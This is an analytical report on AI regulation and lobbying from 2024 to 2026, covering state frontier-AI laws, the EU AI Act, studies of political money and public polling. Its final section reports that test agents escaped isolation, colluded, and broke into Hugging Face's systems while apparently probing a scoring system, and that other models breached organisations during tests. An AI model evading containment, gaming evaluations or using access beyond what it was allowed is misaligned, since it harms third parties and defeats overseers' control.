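Defenders of the revolving door usually argue that government needs people who understand AI, and that most of them work for AI companies. This is hard to dispute for the government institutes that test frontier models, because someone who has never worked with such a model would struggle to judge whether a company's safety tests are any good. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano, who used to run a safety research team at OpenAI, its head of AI safety. Its British counterpart recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI in 2023, and she later became the prime minister's AI adviser.

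Political advisers with industry contacts can be useful too. In May 2026 Krishnan was on the team that got Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models.

The defense justifies hiring such people but not letting them keep their investments. Sacks would have known just as much about AI if he had sold all 400 investments. Requiring officials to sell would deter some candidates, especially investors whose stakes in private companies are hard to sell, and the government would have to decide whether their advice is worth the conflict of interest.

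Stricter ethics rules would also change less than their supporters hope. Trump chose advisers who wanted light regulation, and they would probably have given the same advice if they had owned no shares. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgment, not his conflicts of interest.

The government has also struggled to keep experienced people in charge of its own AI testing. Chris Fall, who ran the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation.

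## What happened to the AI laws that companies opposed?

Most of the AI laws that companies fought hardest eventually passed in weaker form. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the strictest American bill on frontier AI, in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder law, and New York and Illinois followed with similar ones. Colorado repealed a broad AI law before it took effect. But Illinois will require a yearly outside audit starting in 2028, a duty that California lawmakers had given up.

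### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training a model, developers would have had to be able to shut it down completely. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

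OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and xAI supported it, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. In its letter of opposition, OpenAI (2024) stressed its support for federal regulation. Marc Andreessen also opposed the bill. Elon Musk called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass it, Fortune (2024) reported.

Anthropic, the company that campaigns most for regulation, first asked for changes to the bill and got several of them. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a perjury penalty and a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, as the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The amendment that Brookings considered most significant, which Anthropic had requested, stopped the state's attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before harm had happened or was imminent. The final text restricts the large fines in this way, but it still lets the attorney general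 ask a court for an order to stop a violation. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

Some changes made the bill stricter. An earlier version would have started the audits in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the final version moved the start to 2026. The August amendments also required developers to publish their safety protocols instead of sending them only to the regulator.

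Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry before the veto. In his veto message, quoted in The Hill, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also worried that it would hold back innovation.

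The second objection probably mattered more. The law he signed a year later uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue, so it is even more open to the first objection. But it requires much less of the companies it covers.

### What was left in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. The table compares SB 1047 with two versions of SB 53, based on the bill texts and the legislature's analyses.

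| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 in mid-2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Spent over $100 million on training a model | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Same deadlines, but fewer incidents count |
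| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Developer must explain why it released the model | Developer must summarise its risk assessments |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | Not mentioned |
| Damages | Attorney general could sue for them | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million |

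All three versions use the threshold of 10^26 operations.

The drop from the first column to the second mostly reflects the veto and the experts' report. The drop from the second to the third is easier to trace to the bill's opponents. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 13 ways lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The list includes changes to the audits, the revenue threshold and the fine.

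SB 53 also had a less obvious cut to incident reporting before it was signed. The July draft would have required a developer to tell the state within 15 days if, for example, a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights but hadn't yet used them. Under the signed law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft itself is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody can recall stolen weights, and officials may now learn of a theft too late to prevent any harm.

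The largest reduction from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in the fines. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent danger. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford that, so the law depends more on publicity, and on companies wanting to be seen to obey it, than on fines.

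SB 53 did become stricter in one respect. The July draft defined a catastrophe as an incident that killed or seriously injured more than 100 people, and the signed law lowers the threshold to 50. The law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine them if they don't.

Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). In a letter to lawmakers, reproduced by the California Legislature (2025), the company said that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting it. But the letter also gives a good reason to put voluntary practices into law, because competition could otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

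Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. They said it should also cover small developers of dangerous models, and pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Covering start-ups would have made the bill stricter, but it would also have given it many more opponents.

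SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that after Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", provided the state implemented it correctly.

### New York rewrites a bill after passing it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with much larger penalties than those in California's law. But a New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that it is later changed through "chapter amendments". According to MultiState, these range from technical fixes to "significant dilutions" of what lawmakers approved.

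Governor Kathy Hochul opened the negotiations by proposing to replace nearly the whole act with the text of SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won back some of their provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026.

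The table shows the act before and after, next to the Illinois law that followed.

| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with full duties | Spent over $100 million on computing power | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Yearly check | Safety review | No outside audit | Outside audit from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
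| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Hochul cut the fines by 90%, as figures from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* show. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, far shorter than California's usual 15 days. The amended act also has rules on disclosing who owns a developer and on oversight by a state office, neither of which comes from California.

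AI companies may not have been the main reason for the rewrite. SB 53 was already law in California, and a governor might want the same rules simply so that companies can follow one set of procedures. The compromise didn't satisfy everyone in the industry. Leading the Future continued its campaign against Alex Bores, the act's author in the Assembly, after the weaker version became law.

### Illinois brings back the audit

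Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The law looks much more like the Illinois bill that Anthropic had backed than the liability shield that OpenAI had backed, and it adds the audit.

From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent in the California or New York law. California lawmakers had deleted an audit requirement from SB 53 that would have begun in 2030, which shows that a clause an industry defeats in one state can return in another within a year.

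SB 315 also passed with concessions. Lawmakers delayed full implementation into 2028 and removed people's right to sue developers, according to Particle News. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The duty to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The delay gives auditors and developers time to prepare, but it also gives opponents time to win a federal ceiling that could cancel the audits before the first one happens.

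The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Brice described SB 1047 in almost the same terms in 2024. The industry therefore got state rules that in effect apply nationwide, which it had opposed, but with far lighter duties than SB 1047 would have imposed.

California returned to audits in September 2026, when Newsom signed two more bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. AI safety groups supported SB 813 and tech trade associations opposed it. The two laws mainly concern who may carry out an audit and how. Neither CIO Dive nor Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence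 Safety Risks*, mentions a duty for developers to hire an auditor, which Illinois imposes.

### Colorado's law that never took effect

The biggest retreat was in Colorado, though its law was not aimed at frontier AI. Colorado's 2024 act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. It required developers of these systems and businesses using them to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Those businesses would also have needed risk management programs.

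Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act on 17 May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). He then spent two years urging lawmakers to revise it. They failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed its start date from February to 30 June 2026.

As the new date approached, Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, although Musk had supported SB 1047. The Justice Department also went to court, challenging a provision on diversity, equity and inclusion. The legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 12 May 2026, before any court had ruled on either challenge. Polis signed it two days later.

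The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions. It requires that people be told about these tools and gives them rights that include human review. But DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that lawmakers removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. They also dropped the bias audits and the provision that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The new law is broader in one respect, since it no longer exempts small businesses that use these tools, according to Alston & Bird.

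The narrower statute that replaced the Colorado AI Act starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The lawsuits came shortly before the repeal, but they may have affected when Colorado repealed the law more than whether it did. Polis had wanted a weaker law from the start, and the replacement had broad support in both parties. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored it, told CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The two years between the old law's signing and its start date also mattered, because businesses never had to adapt to it and few people would have noticed its loss.

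### Connecticut goes ahead

Connecticut shows that industry pressure doesn't always work. Many Democratic-majority legislatures have considered rules for AI in hiring despite pressure from the tech industry and the White House, but only a few states have such rules (Bloomberg Government's *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs AI Law With Employer Notice Mandate*). Connecticut's legislature passed SB 5 anyway, by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto earlier AI bills (International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*), but he signed this one in late May 2026.

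The 39 sections of SB 5 restrict companion chatbots, and they require employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions about workers and to report mass layoffs caused by AI. SB 5 also protects whistleblowers at frontier AI developers, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains.

Connecticut resisted the pressure to pass nothing, but SB 5 is a weaker counterexample than the votes suggest. The bill's sponsor replaced the whole text shortly before the Senate voted. On employment, the final law requires disclosure but not risk assessments, and it doesn't mention algorithmic discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). This approach to hiring is much like the one Colorado had just retreated to. SB 5's frontier provision is also much narrower than the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

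### Europe delays one set of rules and enforces another

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

The companies got most of what they wanted. An amending law called the Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the National Law Review reported. The European Commission argued for the delay because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That was a real problem and would have been a reason to wait even if no company had complained.

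The Commission's powers over general-purpose models started on 2 August as planned, despite the Omnibus. It can now demand information from developers, test their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, the rate Anthropic had reached by the third quarter of 2026. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation.

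Headlines about a weakened AI Act overstate how much the European delay matters for frontier AI. The postponed rules mostly concern how businesses use AI, and the rules for the companies that build the most capable models are now enforceable. But the Commission hasn't had long to use its new powers, and a maximum fine is a poor guide to what a regulator will impose.

### How much of this was lobbying?

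| Measure | Outcome | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Blocked | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Weakened and enacted | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Weakened and enacted | Signed in amended form in March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with a delay | First duties in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | Signed in September 2026 |
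| Colorado's 2024 act | Delayed, then weakened | Replacement due to start in January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Rewritten and enacted | Duties start between October 2026 and January 2028 |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Delayed | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Enacted on schedule | In force since August 2026 |

We can't infer from these prominent cases how AI bills usually fare. Companies probably didn't fight most of the 131 state AI laws of 2025 this hard.

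Lobbying preceded nearly every cut described above, but that doesn't prove it caused them. Governors Newsom, Hochul and Polis had their own doubts about strict AI laws. Sponsors may also put ambitious clauses into a first draft expecting to trade some away, in which case comparing drafts with final texts exaggerates what the industry won.

The evidence of industry influence is strongest for SB 53, because legislative staff recorded why lawmakers cut it back. The law still kept special protections for whistleblowers and the quarterly summaries of internal risks that developers must send the state, though trade groups objected to both. The record doesn't show why the opposition swayed lawmakers. They may have feared the industry's money, expected another veto, or found some of the objections convincing.

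## Does political money change policy?

Political money helps people get meetings with lawmakers, and it probably works better for stopping bills than passing them. There is much less evidence that the richer side of a dispute usually wins. Most of the good studies cover other industries and the years before super PACs, so they test only part of the claim that AI companies will use their wealth to block binding law.

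### Why the effect is hard to measure

Many donors give to politicians who already agree with them, so a legislator's votes can match a donor's wishes even if the donation changed nothing. Other donors concentrate on wavering legislators, which can hide a real effect. Similarly, hospitals spend the most on their sickest patients, who may die more often than other patients even if the treatment works.

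Studies of whether political donations change policy have contradicted each other for decades. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed them in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). Kalla and Broockman (2016) report in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* that over 75% of the research was inconclusive or pointed against donations changing policy.

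Federal decisions are worth so much to companies that, if donations could buy them, companies should give far more than they do. The 2003 review, "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?", argues that most campaign money came from individuals who gave to take part in politics, without expecting a return. That explanation fits small donors better than it fits Leading the Future, whose main donors have large stakes in AI.

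### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Studies of famous lobbying battles can mislead, because most lobbying concerns matters few people hear about. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues instead drew organisations from lobbying disclosures and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. The 98 issues they collected between 1999 and 2002 ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

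For each issue, the researchers grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side" and checked whether the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues on which the side with more of it won |
|---|---|
| Government allies at the level of committee chairs | 56% |
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 55% |
| Lobbying spending | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | 47% |
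| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 45% |

None of these percentages differs reliably from a coin toss.

Baumgartner and colleagues think the main reason is competition. When a powerful group pushes for a change, its opponents usually organise too. Rich and poor groups also often work together, as when drug companies and AIDS activists both lobbied for public funding for AIDS drugs. One side had far more resources than the other on only 19 of the 98 issues.

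Those 19 issues are the most relevant if AI companies can vastly outspend everyone else. On 12 of them, the side that wanted change was much richer, and it got some change on five, about the same rate as for all 98 issues. On the other seven, the defenders of existing policy were much richer, and policy stayed the same on six. This might mean that money is better at protecting existing policy than at changing it, but seven cases are too few to tell. If existing policy survives 60% of the time anyway, it would survive on at least six of seven issues about one time in six by chance.

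It isn't obvious which group AI belongs to. AI companies far outspend the nonprofits that want regulation, but some AI money also supports regulation.

The study also can't rule out that money influenced policy earlier. Existing policy partly reflects past lobbying, so a group that won years ago may now only need to defend its gains. Frontier AI companies started in an even easier position in Congress because there was no federal law on their models.

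### What a donation buys

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman dealt with the measurement problem by running an experiment. CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group, wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, it recruited about a dozen of its members who had given to political campaigns and asked the local representative's office for a meeting. It told a randomly chosen set of offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that the visitors were constituents.

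Congressional offices that knew about the donations made senior officials available three to four times as often as offices that didn't. Only 2.4% of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available to people they took for ordinary constituents, according to Election Law Blog.

Because CREDO Action assigned the offices at random, shared ideology can't explain the difference. The offices might have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, but only a group with donors among its members can send that signal. The experiment covered one group, one bill and representatives from one party, and it measured access, which may not affect votes.

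The visitors were not big donors. In a summary of their work, Kalla and Broockman suggest that big donors get meetings far more easily, which seems likely. But the largest AI companies may gain less access by donating than other donors would, because officials already want to talk to them. Nvidia's chief executive would probably get a meeting about chip exports even if he had never made a political donation.

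Kalla and Broockman also warn against counting only the money that donors spend. A legislator may treat a rich donor well to keep him from funding an opponent, so money can have influence without being spent. Leading the Future's unspent money could influence legislators in this way.

### Small effects can be worth buying

Lobbying can be very profitable for a company even if it hardly changes what Congress does. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) studied 538 energy policies that appeared in congressional bills in 2007 and 2008. Each policy is a provision on a single issue, such as a tax credit for solar power. Kang tracked each one across bills, since Congress sometimes rejects a bill and later passes part of it in another. Congress enacted 45 of the 538.

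Because lobbying reports don't divide spending by topic, Kang built a model in which four coalitions (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) decide how much to spend lobbying for or against each provision. She then chose the version of the model that best matched the coalitions' total spending, the provisions they lobbied on, and the provisions that became law.

On average, lobbying changed a provision's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. Yet the coalitions made a profit of $1.37 to $1.52 on each dollar they spent on lobbying, because the average provision was worth more than $500 million to them.

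Suppose a new rule would cost an AI company $1 billion, and lobbying would lower the rule's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, from 50% to 48%. The expected saving is

$1 billion × 0.02 = $20 million

The company could sensibly spend up to $20 million, even though this would barely change the rule's chance of passing. Even an effect as small as Kang's average would be worth $500,000 to it. So heavy spending on lobbying is weak evidence that a company gets its way.

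The returns on lobbying are high, but Kang's model suggests that extra money quickly loses its effect, which may explain why companies don't spend much more. A coalition that lobbies alone against a provision lowers the provision's chance of becoming law by up to 0.4 percentage points with $66,000, but by only about 1.2 points with $3 million, more than 45 times as much. This could also be part of the reason Anthropic spends so little of its revenue on lobbying.

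These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, and they come from one industry in one two-year Congress. They also cover only provisions that were already in a bill.

### Why blocking is easier than passing

If a bill has to get through five stages in Congress and has an 80% chance at each, its overall chance is about 33% (0.8⁵). If supporters make one stage certain, the overall chance rises to 41%. If opponents instead cut the chance at that stage to 40%, the overall chance falls to 16%. Real stages aren't independent, but the example shows why opponents can concentrate their effort on one stage while supporters have to work on all of them.

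Opponents have two other advantages, according to Baumgartner and colleagues, whose argument Kang summarises. Congress has limited time, so supporters first have to get its attention, while opponents don't have to do anything to stop a bill that nobody takes up. Opponents can also point to the uncertain consequences of a new policy, an argument that is especially easy to make about AI.

A bill can fail even when almost nobody opposes it. In 1999 nearly 100 business and consumer groups set out to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Their campaign had plenty of money, a popular cause and no organised opponents (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007, *Does Money Buy Power?*). The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with only two votes against. But the Senate's leaders had other priorities, and a last attempt to attach the repeal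 to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons. By the next session the budget surplus was gone, and a tax cut was no longer feasible.

Over four years, existing policy survived on about six in ten of the 98 issues. It is less certain that money adds to this advantage. In Kang's main model, $3 million spent against a provision lowers its chances by up to 1.2 percentage points, while the same sum spent in favour raises them by at most 0.05. But the larger figure is imprecise, and Kang notes that the gap may disappear in a different version of the model. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes the same pattern in a study of the 2009 climate bill, where lobbying was more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose money under the bill.

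Groups that want new law on frontier AI therefore can't expect to win just by matching the industry's spending. They may do better by winning over senior officials. In Baumgartner's study, sides with allies at the level of committee chairs did slightly better, though even that link was weak. Advocates of new AI law can also expect a long wait, since lobbying on 62 of the study's 98 issues went on for at least six years. Over the four years studied, substantial policy changes were more than twice as common as modest ones, so it makes sense to have a complete bill ready.

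The advantage of the status quo also protects laws that these groups have already won, as the failed attempts at preemption suggest. It would equally protect a poorly written AI law, which could last for years after its faults were widely known. Dickinson points out that federal agencies increasingly avoid updating their own rules because the procedure has become so slow and legally risky.

### The evidence on AI companies

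Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and nine named managing the information that reaches policymakers.

These interviews are good evidence of what informed people thought was happening before the industry's super PACs appeared. They can't show how much policy would have differed without the companies' efforts, and experts who talk to each other and read each other's work may share the same mistakes.

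The claim about information is easier to test. Under the theory of information capture, companies gain control of regulation by supplying more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information, and anyone can comment on it. The researchers used AI models to identify the sources each comment cited.

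Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

The finding counts against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with research in public comments, but there are several reasons not to read too much into it:

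- The business category isn't limited to AI developers.
- A developer can describe unpublished test results without citing anything, and regulators may value those more than a list of articles they could find themselves.
- Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave part of this work to them.

Tran and colleagues didn't measure whether the comments changed any regulator's mind, and the earlier research they summarise on that question is mixed. Some studies found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. A study of 854 federal rules found that the binding text didn't change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. For frontier AI, comments probably matter less than lobbying, because Congress hasn't passed a safety statute for agencies to turn into detailed rules.

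### What remains conjecture

A randomised experiment provides strong evidence that donations buy access. There is also good evidence that existing policy usually stays in place. Money plausibly makes it even easier to block changes, but the estimates are too uncertain to show by how much.

Control over the agenda, which Wei's experts mentioned most often, is harder to study because, like the deterrent effect of super PACs, it leaves few records. Kang accepts that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington might keep some policies off the agenda. According to a Cato Institute review of Baumgartner's book, money at least secures a place in policymaking, while the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda.

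There is also some anecdotal evidence. One lobbyist told Baumgartner's team that an ally in Congress had voted the right way on a bill but refused to lead the fight over it. The lobbyist thought the ally hoped to raise money from business, particularly the high-tech industry. The ally's recorded vote alone would have suggested that money made no difference.

The claim that AI money has already kept Congress from regulating frontier AI is also conjecture. The industry may have made a federal law less likely, especially by discouraging legislators from making it a priority. But most attempts to change federal policy fail within four years, regardless of who funds them, so Congress might well have passed no frontier AI law between 2023 and 2026 even if AI companies had not lobbied.

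## Why did support for AI regulation grow in 2026?

Support for AI regulation grew only modestly in 2026 because most Americans already wanted it. Salience, the weight voters give an issue when they judge politicians, changed more. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. By October 2026, 21% did, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

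### Winning while nobody watches

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can cost many people their jobs, but voters rarely follow the rules on them, so parties and legislatures leave the subject to organised managers. The managers get what they want through skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, which Culpepper thinks matter more than campaign donations.

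*Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Politicians resist companies when they think voters are watching. But the public can follow only a few issues at a time, as *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) stresses, so most rules never get this protection.

American Affairs reports that the political scientist Mark A. Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. He found that the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

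If Culpepper is right, AI companies should have had their best years before 2026 and then started to lose.

### What the polls measured

Most of the rise in concern about AI came years before 2026. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. That share kept rising only among adults under 30, from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

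Fear of losing control of AI hasn't grown much either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. That was roughly the same as in August 2025, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies weren't doing enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

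| Opinion | Earlier poll | Later poll | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | roughly 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) | Reuters |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | The Straits Times |
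| There should be more regulation of AI | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) | Navigator Research |
| AI is a top-five issue for the president and Congress | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October 2026) | Navigator Research |

The six-point rise in support for regulation is probably real but not large. The December poll had a margin of error of 3.1 points. If October's was similar, chance alone could produce a difference of about 4.4 points. Most of the growth came from Democrats, whose support rose from 63% to 74%, while support among Republicans rose only from 59% to 61%.

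Navigator's advisers come from progressive groups and unions, but other pollsters also find that majorities in both parties support regulation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter rules.

Small differences between pollsters mean little, because wording and context affect the answers. In mid-March 2026, 59% of Americans told YouGov that the AI industry should be "much more regulated", compared with 35% who said so of tobacco (YouGov's *Industry Regulation poll results* (2026)). Two weeks later, when YouGov asked about AI itself without listing other industries, the figure was 48% (YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026)). So many people are unlikely to have changed their minds in two weeks.

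The year's most quoted figure comes from NBC's November exit poll, in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Other reports, including The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, describe the poll item as "AI and data centers", so it is hard to say how much of the 56% is about AI.

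The exit poll also overstates how decisive AI was. It let voters call any number of issues "major", whereas Navigator's respondents had to choose five, and three times as many chose inflation as chose AI. Gallup found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

### Data centers and dangerous models

Opposition to data centers grew much faster than support for AI regulation. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) found that only 32% of registered voters opposed building a data center in their community in December 2025. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026 put opposition at 49%. By August it was 65%, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), and in the NBC exit poll it was 76%. The surveys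 used different samples and questions, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of 44 points.

People's reasons often have little to do with frontier AI. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Auditing frontier models would not address concerns about the local water supply.

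Voters who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose a local data center, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Other polls suggest that people also worry about dangerous models. When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, more than chose jobs and the economy. The safety category includes both scams and threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many people fear each. About eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Associated Press' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

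Politicians could still satisfy voters on data centers and neglect frontier models. Culpepper describes a similar pattern in Hungary after the financial crisis, when the government heavily taxed unpopular foreign banks but kept its deals with German carmakers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At first, neither company knew what the agents had done.

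METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was supposed to have isolated about 1,200 agents from each other, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring system worked.

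Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents gave advocates of regulation a real case of AI systems escaping control, but the polls don't show an immediate political effect. In August, 11% of Americans put AI among their top five issues, and the larger increases came in September and October. By then an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed this news. Candidates were also campaigning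 hard against data centers.

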